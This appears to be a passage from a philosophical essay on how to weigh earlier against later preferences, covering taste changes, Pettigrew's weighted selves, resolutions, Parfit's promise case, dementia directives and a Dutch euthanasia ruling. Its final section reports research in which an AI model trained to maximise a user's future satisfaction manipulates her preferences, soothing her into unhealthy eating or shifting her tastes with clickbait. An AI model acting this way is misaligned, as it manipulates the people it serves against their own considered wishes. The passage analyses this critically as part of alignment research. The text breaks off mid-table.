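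Self-reports are useful here because they could have matched the ratings and mostly didn't. They are weaker evidence about any one person, since the choice blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely give reasons for answers they never gave. Keswani and colleagues also found that when people scored the importance of each feature at the end of the fifth session, those with steady answers tended to rate more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on. The difference between the groups was slight, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead. The mismatch between scores and choices doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was mistaken, because a person can care about a feature that rarely changes their choice.

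Asking for reasons in every session would be better. If a woman says in the second session that she has begun to doubt whether drinking should count, and her choices change in the third, she at least didn't make up the doubt to explain the choices. But people who have to explain themselves every two days will think about the question more than they otherwise would, and may change their minds as a result.

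Researchers could also show people their own inconsistencies, as Keswani and colleagues suggest for those who keep weighing many features. A participant who learns that she chose one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday might say that she misread the screen, that she has since changed her mind, or that both patients deserved the kidney equally. Her choices alone don't distinguish these explanations. But she may find it hard to admit that she was wavering. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which people judged leaders who abandoned a moral stance to be hypocritical and ineffective. She may instead say that she changed her mind, or pick one of the two patients and stick to that choice. If her later choices are consistent because she was shown the conflict, they don't show that she had a settled view before.

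Longer intervals would at least separate passing moods from lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that short-term studies find little lasting change in adults' attitudes and values, while longer-term studies increasingly find it after major life transitions. A study that asks people about kidneys for two weeks would miss nearly all such changes.

But it is hard to keep people in a study for that long. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger kidney study, only 132 completed five sessions, and those who stay may be unusually steady or unusually interested in the subject. More also happens to people in ten years than in two weeks. A woman who trains as a nurse between two surveys may give different answers because she has learned how often transplants fail (a derived change), come to care about patients she used to blame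 (possibly value adoption), or picked up the habits of her ward (possibly drift). All three changes could last for the rest of her life.

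## Weighing earlier and later preferences

Even if Joan and Colin knew exactly why they stopped eating meat, they might still not know what to tell the butcher. They also need a rule for choosing between an earlier preference and a later one when the two conflict.

Philosophers have considered four simple rules. Joan could act only on the preferences she has now. She could count her preferences at every time of her life equally. She could follow her latest preference, even if she only expects to have it. Or she could give each of her past, present and future selves a weight and act on the weighted total of their preferences.

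| Rule | Joan's change of taste | Colin's change of moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Act on present preferences | Refuse the beef | Refuse the beef |
| Count all times equally | Refuse it, if she only ever wanted beef she would enjoy | Accept it, if decades of wanting meat outweigh his years of objecting to it |
| Let the latest preference win | Refuse it, unless she expects her taste to return | Refuse it, unless he expects to stop caring about animals |
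| Give each self a weight | Refuse it, on almost any weights | Depends on the weights |

The third rule suits Joan, who would be sensible to freeze the beef if she expected to like steak again by spring. It doesn't suit Colin because he, like Nagel's young man, would think his later values mistaken.

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve explains why changes of taste cause little trouble. He describes a woman who ranks everything by the pleasure it gives her. She plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by her birthday she prefers steak. We can easily work out which dinner is better for her, because she has always thought she should eat whatever she would enjoy more.

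Voorhoeve calls the woman's preference between fish and steak "limited", because it compares situations while her tastes stay fixed. An "extended" preference also compares tastes. For example, she might rather be a music lover at a concert than a food lover at a good restaurant. Her extended preferences stayed the same when she went off fish. Colin's extended preferences changed, because he used to be happy with his appetite for bacon and his clear conscience, but now he wouldn't take them back.

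### The artist and the banker

Voorhoeve's hard case is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and come to love banking. On a scale from 0 for the worst life open to him to 1 for the best, Paul rates his present life at 0.8, so he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. As an artist, he rates the life of a contented banker at 0.3, but he would rate it at 1 if he became that banker.

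If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, becoming a banker improves his life from 0.8 to 1, although he is now sure it would make his life worse. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, becoming a banker makes him worse off, and we would still have to say so years after he had stopped believing it. Averaging his preferences, weighted by how long he holds each, also has odd results. If he was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, evening classes in art appreciation would improve his life even though he now sees no value in them.

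Voorhoeve wanted a standard of welfare that a government could use, and suggested a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure and success in their main projects. This may suit a government, but it won't help Paul choose between art school and business school, because he and the banker disagree about how much wealth matters compared with art.

One reason to follow the latest preference is that the later self has to live with the result. But the choice itself may cause the person to approve of it, much as the shock therapy in Rawls's example created the patient's approval. Pettigrew discusses the same problem for nudges, which steer people towards an option by the way the options are presented.

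Sometimes a person can foresee that she will regret whatever she does. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards, so she would think the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist discussed a similar case, in which someone will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. He argued that how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant to what it is prudent for her to do. That leaves how much she would favour each life while living it. Suppose that if she married, she would rate marriage at 7 and single life at 8, and if she stayed single, she would rate single life at 3 and marriage at 4. She would prefer the other life in both cases, but she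 would be much happier with her own if she married.

Bykvist's point breaks the deadlock, but it doesn't by itself settle how much her present attitude to each life should count, and Paul considers that question decisive.

### An average of selves

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves with different values. He explains on Cardiff University's blog that he sees himself this way, and that his present self makes decisions on behalf of the whole group.

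The group of selves can rely on the present self's beliefs, because all its members want to get the facts right and the present self has already tried its best to do so. But they have no such common aim about values, at least if there are no facts about what is valuable. A self whose values the others ignored would have grounds for complaint. Pettigrew therefore takes a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome, with weights that add up to 1. The person should choose the option with the highest expected value, using these averages as the values of the outcomes.

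One of his characters, Aneri, can work as a conservation officer for her local council or train as a police officer. Police work would give her very little autonomy, which would frustrate her given her present values. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and she expects that police work would lead her to value conformity more.

Suppose the conservation job, option A, is worth 6 to Aneri now and 5 to the self it would produce. The police job, option B, is worth 3 to her now and 9 to the self it would produce. If her present self has weight w and her later self has the rest, the averages are

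A = 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w

B = 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

A is better only if 5 + w is greater than 9 − 6w, so w must be more than 4/7, or about 57%.

The other three rules are special cases of this one. If Aneri considers only her present preferences, w is 1 and she chooses conservation by 6 to 3. If she lets the latest preference win, w is 0 and she joins the police by 9 to 5. If she gives the two selves equal weight, she joins the police by 6 to 5.5. If she counts every year equally, her later self gets more weight, because most people choose a career when they are young. With nine years as her later self for every year as her present one, w is 0.1 and she joins the police by 8.4 to 5.1.

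Pettigrew admits that the averages can depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. He replies that she should describe them in enough detail to include everything any of her selves would care about.

### What fixes the weights

The outcome depends on w, and Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few limits on it. The limits he does accept are closer to moral ones. Beyond those, he offers only considerations that may help people set their own weights, all based on Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. Two selves may be connected because one made sacrifices that benefited the other, because they share memories and beliefs, or because they have similar values on the matters at stake.

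Another of his characters, Blandine, spent years preparing to be a musician, often practising when she would rather have been with her friends. Then her values suddenly changed, and now she wants to study physics. On the day a university offers her a place, some friends ask her to join their band. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her old ambition some weight, because she earned the place through work her earlier selves did for the sake of music. He compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her, and who lets her grandmother's wishes tip her decision towards going to university.

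But the grandmother still had her ambition when she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that if we think of Blandine as a series of selves, her earlier selves never abandoned the ambition, because they still wanted to be musicians when they ceased to exist. But this is true of every change of mind. Colin's younger self never abandoned his preference for bacon in this sense either. Colin could give that self so little weight that his later selves outweigh it, but he could never simply correct its mistake.

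None of the three connections depends on how a person's values came to change. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that values can change through outside forces, from within, or without any specific catalyst. Suppose Aneri joins the police and comes to value conformity. This might be because she saw a witness get hurt when a colleague ignored the rules, or because she got used to taking orders. If her new values would be equally far from her present ones in both cases, she has no reason to give them more weight in one case than in the other. Pettigrew does consider giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as a self that has come to value the oppression around it, but valuing conformity isn't impermissible.

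A policewoman who has drifted into liking orders may enjoy her days as much as one who has learned why orders matter, so Aneri has no reason to count her later self's enjoyment for less just because her values would have drifted. But she should discount her later self's opinion that a disciplined life is better, since she expects to form that opinion without learning anything that supports it.

Suppose that 5 of the 9 points for the police job come from enjoyment and 4 from this opinion, and that all 5 points for the later conservation officer come from enjoyment. If the opinion would be mere drift, Aneri should leave out the 4 points, which makes the police job worth only 3w + 5(1 − w), or 5 − 2w. Conservation then wins unless her present self has no weight at all. If she would form the opinion by learning what happens when officers ignore the rules, she has reason to keep the points. In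 practice, people can't separate enjoyment from opinion so neatly, because they enjoy work more when they believe in it. But the example shows why the later self's preferences shouldn't all get the same weight.

### Whose scale?

The calculation also assumes that 6 points mean the same to Aneri now as they will to her later self. In standard decision theory, these numbers are like temperatures, which can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling all of a person's figures would describe her values equally well. But if we double only the later self's figures, conservation scores 10 − 4w and the police 18 − 15w. Conservation then wins only if w is more than 8/11, or about 73%, up from 57%, although nothing about either self has changed.

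Pettigrew acknowledges that some philosophers, including Rachael Briggs, have doubted that we can compare the scales of a person's different selves at all. We could have every self rate its worst possible life at 0 and its best at 1, on a scale like the one Voorhoeve uses for Paul's lives. But this assumes that the difference between the best life and the worst matters equally to every self. A man who was passionate at twenty and is placid at seventy might say that the difference mattered far more to him at twenty.

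People do make rough comparisons of this kind. Someone who used to lie awake over football results, and now forgets to check them, knows that he cares less than he did. But he has experienced both states, while Aneri has to guess how strongly her future self will feel. She may be able to tell that the difference is large, but not whether the right figure is 57% or 73%.

### The pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being offered a pill that would wipe out all his present desires. He is married to Sam, loves particular friends and relatives, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. After taking the pill, he would want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These desires are so easy to satisfy that, by taking the pill, he would get more of what he wanted over his whole life.

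Rawls called people who would accept such an offer "bare persons." They would drop any conviction or loyalty if a different one promised more satisfaction overall. A bare person seems unable to be devoted to Sam, because he would leave Sam as soon as he learned of a set of desires that was easier to satisfy.

Suppose Arneson's present life is worth 8 to him now and would still be worth 8 to him later. Life on the pill is worth 1 to him now and would be worth 20 to his later self. With equal weights, life on the pill scores higher, by 10.5 to 8. Pettigrew can avoid this result by giving less weight to selves with very different values. Here the later self's weight would have to be below 7/19, or about 37%. But a stronger pill might make him rate his life at 100, and then that weight would have to be below about 7%.

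Pettigrew deals with a similar problem in the case of Fernando, who wants to arrange now for a tenth of his pension to go to charity but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. If the weight given to his older self's preferences depended only on how far off retirement is, his older self would get his way as long as he wanted the money badly enough. Pettigrew therefore lets the weight fall as the older self's values move further from Fernando's present ones. The weight has to fall fast enough, because if it only halved each time the older self's desire became ten times stronger, a sufficiently fanatical older self would still win.

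Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. If so, Sam had no reason, for Arneson's sake, to hide the bottle. Other philosophers hold that we have reason to satisfy the preferences people have, but not to create new preferences just so that we can satisfy them. This view gives us no reason to take the pill, but it also makes adopting new values harder to justify. The love of Noh that Ruth might acquire would give her no reason to study it for a year, so she would have to rely on her present curiosity.

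A simpler account is that the pill would change what Arneson wants without showing him anything wrong with philosophy or anything good about television. His later pleasure would be real and would count for something, but his later opinion that he was right to leave Sam would not count, because he would hold it whether or not it was true.

### Does a foreseen desire give a reason now?

All these averages rest on the assumption that a desire a person will have later gives her some reason to act today. MacIntosh denies this. In his view, a desire I expect to have is more like a force of nature, which I have to work with or around to get what I want now. He imagines someone who most wants a demanding career but foresees that he will develop a strong desire for children, which would probably ruin it. This person should train for a less demanding job, because otherwise he might end up in temporary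 work. His future desire affects his decision only by changing his chances of getting what he already wants.

MacIntosh adds that many people want their later lives to go well, and that this present desire gives them a reason to provide for their later desires. So he and Pettigrew may give the same advice in ordinary cases. They differ over someone who does not care how their later life goes.

Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff without a rope. Friends warn him that he could spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, and he says he couldn't care less. David Sobel, who also thinks reasons come from what people care about, would reply that the mountaineer has a reason to be careful anyway. According to Sobel's "transfer principle", if you will later have a reason to get something,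 you have a reason now to help bring it about.

Sobel defends the principle by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns. Shemmer objects that this assumes what Sobel has to prove, namely that future concerns already count. My birthday in ten years will be mine, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. The principle also seems to demand too much. Suppose a scholar foresees that he will lose all his intellectual interests and live only for money. He sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't appeal to him. It would be strange if he had to start working towards his future self's fortune now.

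Shemmer himself thinks that future reasons sometimes count now, depending on how steady an attitude towards the future a person is justified in keeping. People often misjudge what they care about. The mountaineer may be sincere but wrong when he says that he doesn't mind being disabled, and a settled policy of taking future injuries seriously would protect him from acting on this mistake.

Another difference is that a broken back will hurt the mountaineer regardless of any change in values, whereas the scholar will care about the fortune only if he comes to live for money. We can therefore insist that the mountaineer use a rope without telling the scholar to start saving for a later self he doesn't want to become.

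### Dinner and the kidney

Joan loved steak for thirty years but now dislikes it, and she can't justify the dislike. Still, if her sister served her steak tonight because of those thirty years, it would spoil her dinner. The dinner is meant to please Joan, and whether it does depends on her taste when she eats it. So a preference that arrived for no reason can override one that lasted much longer. If her sister is planning a meal for next month, she should go by what Joan is likely to enjoy then, even if Joan's taste is still drifting.

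Suppose a woman sits on a hospital committee that decides which patient gets a kidney. In January she thinks past drinking shouldn't count against a patient. By June she thinks it should, though she hasn't learned anything new and can't say what changed. Her verdict has drifted as Joan's taste did, but the committee isn't allocating the kidney to please her. Her job is to judge how strong each patient's claim is, and a shift in her attitude doesn't weaken the drinker's claim. Her June verdict therefore shouldn't override her January one merely because she holds it now.

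This doesn't mean the January verdict was correct. If she had reasons for it that she still accepts, she should go by them. If she had no more reason for it than for the June one, she should admit she doesn't have a settled view and ask what could make drinking relevant. If she spent the spring on a transplant ward and learned something that bears on the question, she should go by the June verdict because of what she learned.

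Even if values depend entirely on our attitudes, as Street thinks, the woman can check her June verdict against her other attitudes. If she still thinks that surgeons should treat skiers' broken legs without asking whose fault the accident was, she can ask why drinkers are different. Joan, by contrast, doesn't have to reconcile her dislike of steak with anything else she thinks.

Some arbitrary preferences about a person's own comfort don't deserve this respect either. For example, an arbitrary number led some students to ask for more money to hear an unpleasant noise, but that was no reason to pay them more, since they wouldn't have suffered more.

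Other preferences combine a taste with a judgement. If a man's affection for his wife fades for no reason, he will enjoy their evenings together less, and he can't change that by recalling how he felt at thirty. But his loss of feeling doesn't settle whether he should look after her when she is ill. Likewise, the woman on the committee may find one of the patients irritating, which is a good reason not to have dinner with him but doesn't settle what she should decide about him as a committee member.

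## When an earlier self tries to bind a later one

Joan paid for her half of the cow without suspecting that she would stop liking beef. Other people see a change coming and try to stop it from taking effect. Before he heard the sirens, Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. They were right to ignore him when he later ordered them to untie him, just as a friend is right to keep a drunk woman's car keys when she asks for them back.

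Those cases are easy. It is harder to say how far an earlier self's authority extends when people try to bind themselves for decades, or to settle what should happen once they can no longer understand the document they signed.

### The second glass

Most people who expect temptation have no one to restrain them and have to rely on their own decisions. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes someone who likes wine with dinner and also likes to work afterwards, which she can do after one glass but not after two. When she thinks about her dinners in general, she prefers one glass to two, so she adopts a policy of stopping at one. In the middle of dinner, though, she would rather have a second glass just this once.

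Philosophers commonly assume that a person should choose the option she ranks highest at the time she acts. If a drinker refuses wine only because she decided to earlier, she seems to be following a rule for its own sake, which Bratman calls "policy worship".

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* points out that it would be silly to call a plan to make pizza rather than pasta a resolution. Holton thinks people are weak-willed when they give up their resolutions too easily, which differs from acting against their own judgement. A man who is convinced that he should stop eating meat, but has never intended to, is inconsistent without being weak-willed. He becomes weak-willed if he keeps vowing to stop and then giving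 in when he sees a rare steak.

Temptation often changes what people judge best as well as what they want. A smoker reaching for a cigarette may sincerely believe that one more will do no harm and that next week would be a better time to stop. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, quotes Holton's claim that temptation normally causes such a "judgment shift". If Holton is right, the smoker can't protect herself by asking what she now thinks best, because the temptation has already affected her answer.

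Holton advises against reopening the question. The smoker can remind herself that she has given up, and why, while her resolution stays in force. If she suspends it to reconsider everything, she will probably abandon it. He cites experiments in which the psychologist Walter Mischel offered children one cookie now or two if they waited. Children who could see the cookies found it much harder to wait, even when they were looking at the two they would get for waiting. The children who succeeded mostly distracted themselves, some by singing and one by taking a nap.

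This also explains how it can be rational to hold out when giving in would look sensible on reflection. A healthy young smoker loses almost nothing by having this morning's cigarette, and she might reasonably smoke it if she considered it by itself. But she has good reason not to, because people who refuse to reopen such questions tend to do better at meeting their long-term goals. Holton allows exceptions. If someone resolves on a whim to go two days without water and is desperately thirsty after one, he is merely stubborn to carry on.

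Critics doubt that the method works as well as Holton thinks. Liberman argues in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that an intention not to reconsider is as open to temptation as the intention it is supposed to protect. Schwenkler (2024) adds in *How Temptation Works* that people often give in without reconsidering anything. A pianist who has decided not to drink before performing may tell himself that he is ordering wine only to be polite, or that dinner is earlier than usual, and still think he is keeping to his decision. Making the decision perfectly rigid is not a solution, since nobody should resolve to run every morning even with an injured ankle.

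Even if the drinker can keep to one glass, she needs a reason to side with her policy over what she wants at the table. Bratman's answer is that she knows she will regret the second glass if she drinks it and be glad if she doesn't. Someone who makes plans normally identifies with how she will see things later, so the drinker has grounds to discount a preference she expects to regret acting on. The policy is also better evidence of where she stands, because it shapes her evenings over months, while her wish for another glass concerns only this evening.

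On this account, the earlier preference wins because the woman holds it both before dinner and at her desk afterwards, and rejects it only at the table, not because it came first.

Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, tests Bratman's condition with the case of Yuri, who has fallen in love with Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. All three know that he would do well to stick to one. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret breaking a vow, and if he is discontented, he will be sorry whichever woman he stays with. So a person can have reason to stick to a commitment without meeting Bratman's condition. Regret can also mislead in the other direction, for much the same reasons that later gladness can. A woman brought up to think pleasure sinful may regret a second drink on an evening when she had no work to do.

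The drinker's change of ranking is unlikely to be value adoption. Her ranking changes when the bottle arrives, as she could have predicted at breakfast, and she has learned nothing since then about wine or her work. She still prefers one glass as a habit and wants an exception only for tonight. If she had come to value long dinners more than productive evenings, she would want to change the habit.

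But a brief change can still respond to a reason. At a friend's funeral on Saturday, a man may see that he has neglected his children, and by Monday he may be back at the office until nine. He may have seen more clearly at the funeral. To find out, he should ask himself on Monday what was wrong with what he thought on Saturday. The drinker can answer the equivalent question, but the father may not be able to answer his.

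### A promise to a young man

Bratman's condition doesn't help when the later self won't be sorry. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he changes his mind and asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

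Someone we have made a promise to can normally release us from it. Parfit compared this to the case of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. Someone who has promised a friend never to give them cigarettes may ignore the friend's later pleas, but only because addiction clouds the friend's judgement, as the Sirens' song clouded Ulysses's. We can suppose that nothing clouds the middle-aged landowner's judgement.

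Parfit concluded that the wife can think she is still bound by her promise only if the man now asking isn't, in some sense, the man she promised. He thought she could sincerely believe this. In his view, a person's survival over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, and connections such as memory and character can weaken. The wife loves the young man she married and may feel bound to him as a widow feels bound by a promise to her late husband, and nobody alive can release her.

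Parfit also held that weaker connections between earlier and later selves may reduce the obligation of whoever made the promise. If the years have changed the wife as much as her husband, she may owe the young man less than she supposes. And if the older landowner is a different self, the young man arranged to give away what someone else would otherwise have owned. Parfit thought we should stop people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. Giving away an estate may not be such a wrong, but the older man, who is also her husband, has to live on whatever is left.

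The wife might do better to ask why he changed. Parfit describes the ideals as fading. Suppose the older man admits that the peasants have a better claim to the land than he does, but he minds this less than he used to and he likes the house. His preference has drifted while his judgement has stayed the same. By refusing, she would be holding him to something he still believes, and she wouldn't need to decide that the young man she married is dead.

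Suppose instead that a neighbour gave his land away and moneylenders owned most of it within three years. The husband now wants to keep the title and let the land to the peasants at a very low rent. He still wants what the young man wanted, but has learned something about how to get it. If his wife refuses out of loyalty to the young man, she may frustrate the hope he asked her to protect.

It is less clear what she should do if he has come to reject the ideal itself after years of reading and argument. The promise covers this case, because he asked her to refuse if he ever changed his mind. But he asked because he was afraid his ideals would fade, and he couldn't have assessed arguments he had not yet heard. A young man in a cult could just as sincerely ask his wife never to help him leave. Foreseeing a change lets someone prepare for it, but doesn't show that his present values are right.

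So the older man's reasons should count for something, but she has reason to be suspicious, because his new opinion lets him keep a fortune. She could ask whether he began to doubt before the estates were his, and whether he would defend the property of a landlord he dislikes. She would still face these questions if she gave each of his selves a weight, as Pettigrew suggests. She should also consider the peasants. If they know about the document and have made plans around it, their claim doesn't depend on which of his selves she made the promise to.

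### Margo

Unlike the Russian, some people can no longer discuss the commitments they once made. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) reports that Andrew Firlik, a medical student who knew her, described her as severely incapacitated but also as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a document refusing all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia, partly because she thought a life without self-awareness wasn't worth living. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

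Dworkin thought that Margo's doctors should follow the document. Jaworska (1999) explains in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* that he thought this would both promote her well-being and respect her autonomy. His argument from well-being is that people have an interest not only in pleasant experiences but also in living well by their own convictions, for example by being a good parent or being independent. He called interests of the second kind critical interests. They can outlast a person's awareness of them, like the grandmother's interest in the farm. Dworkin thought that Margo could no longer form critical interests, so the ones she had before her illness still counted. His argument from autonomy is that we let people make their own choices so that they can shape their lives according to their character. He thought Margo had lost that ability, so respecting her autonomy meant respecting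 what she decided while she had it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued that the interests of incompetent patients depend on their present physical and mental capacities. On this view, Margo loses nothing by lacking independence, because she can no longer care about it, but she would lose a great deal by dying of a curable infection. Dresser also doubted that healthy people know enough about dementia to decide their treatment in advance. Someone who pictures only fear and humiliation when she signs an advance directive has not considered what to do if she turns out to be happy.

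Both views have awkward consequences. If past values had no bearing on a patient's interests, a nursing home could give an observant Jew with dementia bacon every morning without acting against his interests, provided he liked it. Most people would think the staff had wronged him. Dworkin's view requires a nurse to withhold antibiotics from a woman with pneumonia who is plainly enjoying her day, because she once signed a directive refusing them. Parfit's view of persons makes this harder to justify. If few psychological connections are left between the woman who signed the directive and the woman who is now ill, it starts to look like one person's decision about another's life.

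Jaworska accepted much of what Dworkin said about critical interests but denied that patients with dementia can no longer form them. According to discussion questions from Oxford University Press, a crucial step in her challenge is the claim that a person can value something without having a conception of her life as a whole. For example, a retired teacher who no longer knows what year it is might insist on showing new residents the way to the dining room, and feel ashamed when she snaps at one of them. She values helping them and doesn't merely enjoy it, because she thinks she would be wrong to stop. She can still decide what is worth doing, even if she needs a nurse to tell her where the dining room is.

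If Jaworska is right, doctors can't assume that an old document contains their patient's only opinion about what matters. They have to find out what she values now, which may vary from patient to patient and perhaps from morning to afternoon. Jaworska's argument doesn't settle what to do about Margo, who may enjoy things without valuing them. A patient can also value something and still be unable to reconsider her old view of dementia. The teacher may have no opinion about antibiotics, but she wants to help the residents tomorrow, and she has to be alive to do that.

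### The sedative in the coffee

Dutch courts had to judge a real case in which the patient was far from content. Pans (2022) summarised the facts. The woman was 74 and had written requests for euthanasia in 2012 and 2015. In the first, she asked to receive it when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat competent. By April 2016 she was in a nursing home, where she was angry and frightened, cried a great deal and wandered at night. She could no longer express her wishes well, and her wish to die came and went. Her doctor didn't discuss the euthanasia with her, secretly put a sedative in her coffee and then gave the injection. During the injection she rose, either to resist or because it startled her.

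Under the euthanasia law in force in the Netherlands since 2002, a competent patient aged 16 or over can put a request in writing, and if she later becomes unable to express her will, a doctor may treat the document as her request. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an insert in the code of the committees that review every case afterwards, gives advanced dementia as an example of such inability. A minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the law's six requirements of due care also apply to written requests. One is that the patient's suffering must be unbearable, with no prospect of improvement.

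Until 2018, no doctor had been prosecuted for performing euthanasia under this law, according to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie (2020). In September 2019 the district court in The Hague cleared the doctor of criminal liability. It found the woman's statement clear enough, and held that the doctor didn't have to check with a deeply demented patient whether she still wanted to die. The Procurator General then appealed "in the interest of the law", a procedure for settling a legal question. On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia (Hoge Raad, 2020); doctors are not required to do so.

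The permission has limits. VBK's *Hoge Raad spreekt zich uit* (2020), a law firm's note on the judgment, says that a doctor may have to conclude that the patient's actual condition isn't the one she foresaw in her request. The requirement of unbearable suffering also needs particular attention in advanced dementia. In July 2020 two ministers wrote to parliament that the main questions in the judgments were whether a patient must confirm the request aloud and whether a doctor must always inform a patient who can no longer decide (Tweede Kamer, *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, 2020). That November the review committees announced that a written statement stays valid even if the patient is deeply demented and no longer knows what she is saying (NRC, *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie*, 2020).

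Cardinal Eijk, replying for the Dutch bishops in *Kardinaal Eijk reageert op uitspraak Hoge Raad over euthanasie bij demente vrouw*, asked whether a declaration the woman had signed four years earlier still expressed her actual will. The question is fair, because her wish to die came and went. If on some days she had a view about whether to go on living, and understood her reason for it, her doctor should have taken that view seriously. But a patient may also say no because she is frightened or hasn't understood the question. In that case, it is doubtful that she has any present will on the matter that the declaration could misrepresent.

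Dutch law wouldn't allow a doctor to give Margo a lethal injection while she is happy, whatever she once wrote. A patient with advanced dementia must have asked for euthanasia earlier and must be suffering unbearably now. These requirements avoid the conflict between Dworkin and Dresser by permitting euthanasia only when the earlier wish and the present suffering both support it. They don't settle whether Margo's doctors should treat her pneumonia, because she refused treatment but didn't ask for euthanasia.

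### When nobody can reconsider

The people in these cases differ in whether they can still think about the matter, what they foresaw, and whether their old outlook will return.

| | Can the later self reason about it? | What did the earlier self foresee? | Will the old outlook return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drinker | Yes, though the wine sways her | The change and its cause | Yes, the same evening |
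| Ulysses | Barely | The change and its cause | Yes, once the ship has passed |
| The Russian | Yes | That his ideals might fade | Perhaps, if someone persuades him |
| Margo | Apparently not | The illness, but perhaps not the happiness | No |

An earlier self has the least authority over a later self who can reason well, because the later self can hear and answer the earlier one's arguments. So the older Russian's wife should listen to him, but the sailors needn't listen to Ulysses while he is tied to the mast. The sailors can also ask Ulysses the next day whether they did right. Bratman's condition can't be applied to Margo, because she will never be able to feel glad that her doctors followed the document or sorry that they ignored it.

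If the doctors cured the pneumonia because treatment leaves the decision open, the same argument would apply to every later infection, and the document would never take effect. They would do better to ask what Margo foresaw. If she wrote that she wanted no treatment even if she seemed happy, she had considered the life she now has. If she wrote only about misery, her doctors would be applying her instructions to a situation she never had in mind.

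Margo's preferences didn't drift, even though she has lost a value for good and sees no reason for the change. People who drift can normally still consider what they used to want. Joan can remember liking steak, and Parfit's former poet still thought that poetry was worth writing. Margo can no longer think about whether self-awareness matters, so she can't notice that she has changed. She hasn't adopted a value either, because she didn't discover that contentment is enough, the way someone who once despised a quiet life might after learning what was good about it.

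This makes it a mistake to treat her happiness as a judgment against her earlier decision. Colin can dismiss his old appetite for bacon because he has thought about it and disagrees with his younger self, but Margo has not come to disagree with hers. If a nurse asks whether she would like jam or honey, her answer should settle it, as Joan's taste settles what Joan has for dinner. But the only answer she ever gave about whether this life is worth prolonging is the one in the document. That nobody has contradicted it is a reason to take it seriously, but not obviously enough to justify letting a happy woman die of pneumonia.

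## What a system that learns preferences should do when they change

Margo's doctors have to choose between what she once wanted and what she seems to want now, but they didn't cause the change. An AI system that learns people's preferences may also have changed those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

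So far the assistant is like the friend with the car keys. But suppose its designers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant will then soothe her until she eats badly without guilt. By the end she really is satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

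Designers usually assume that a person's preferences are fixed. If the preferences are changing independently of the system, a system built on this assumption will infer them incorrectly. Given ten years of Joan's shopping, half with steak and half without, it might conclude that she doesn't care about steak either way, when she used to love it and then stopped liking it. If the system itself is changing her preferences, the designers may not notice, because their model doesn't represent the change. But training can favour actions that make people easier to please, even if nobody intended it.

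### A score that can change

Engineers often train such systems with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens by how much the person wants it. The system learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns a high total score. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, has one reward function that never changes.

Carroll and colleagues extend this model to people who change. Their version has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the system can take, and a set of states the person's mind can be in. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function. The model also contains a transition rule,

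T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

which gives the probability of the next state of the world s and the next state of mind θ, given the present ones and the system's action a. So an action can change the standards by which the person will judge later actions.

Suppose an app shows a woman three items, one after another. At first she values a news report at 1 and clickbait at 0. A single piece of clickbait changes her preferences, and from then on she values clickbait at 3 and news at 0.

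| | By her initial preferences | By those she holds at each step | By her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All news | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
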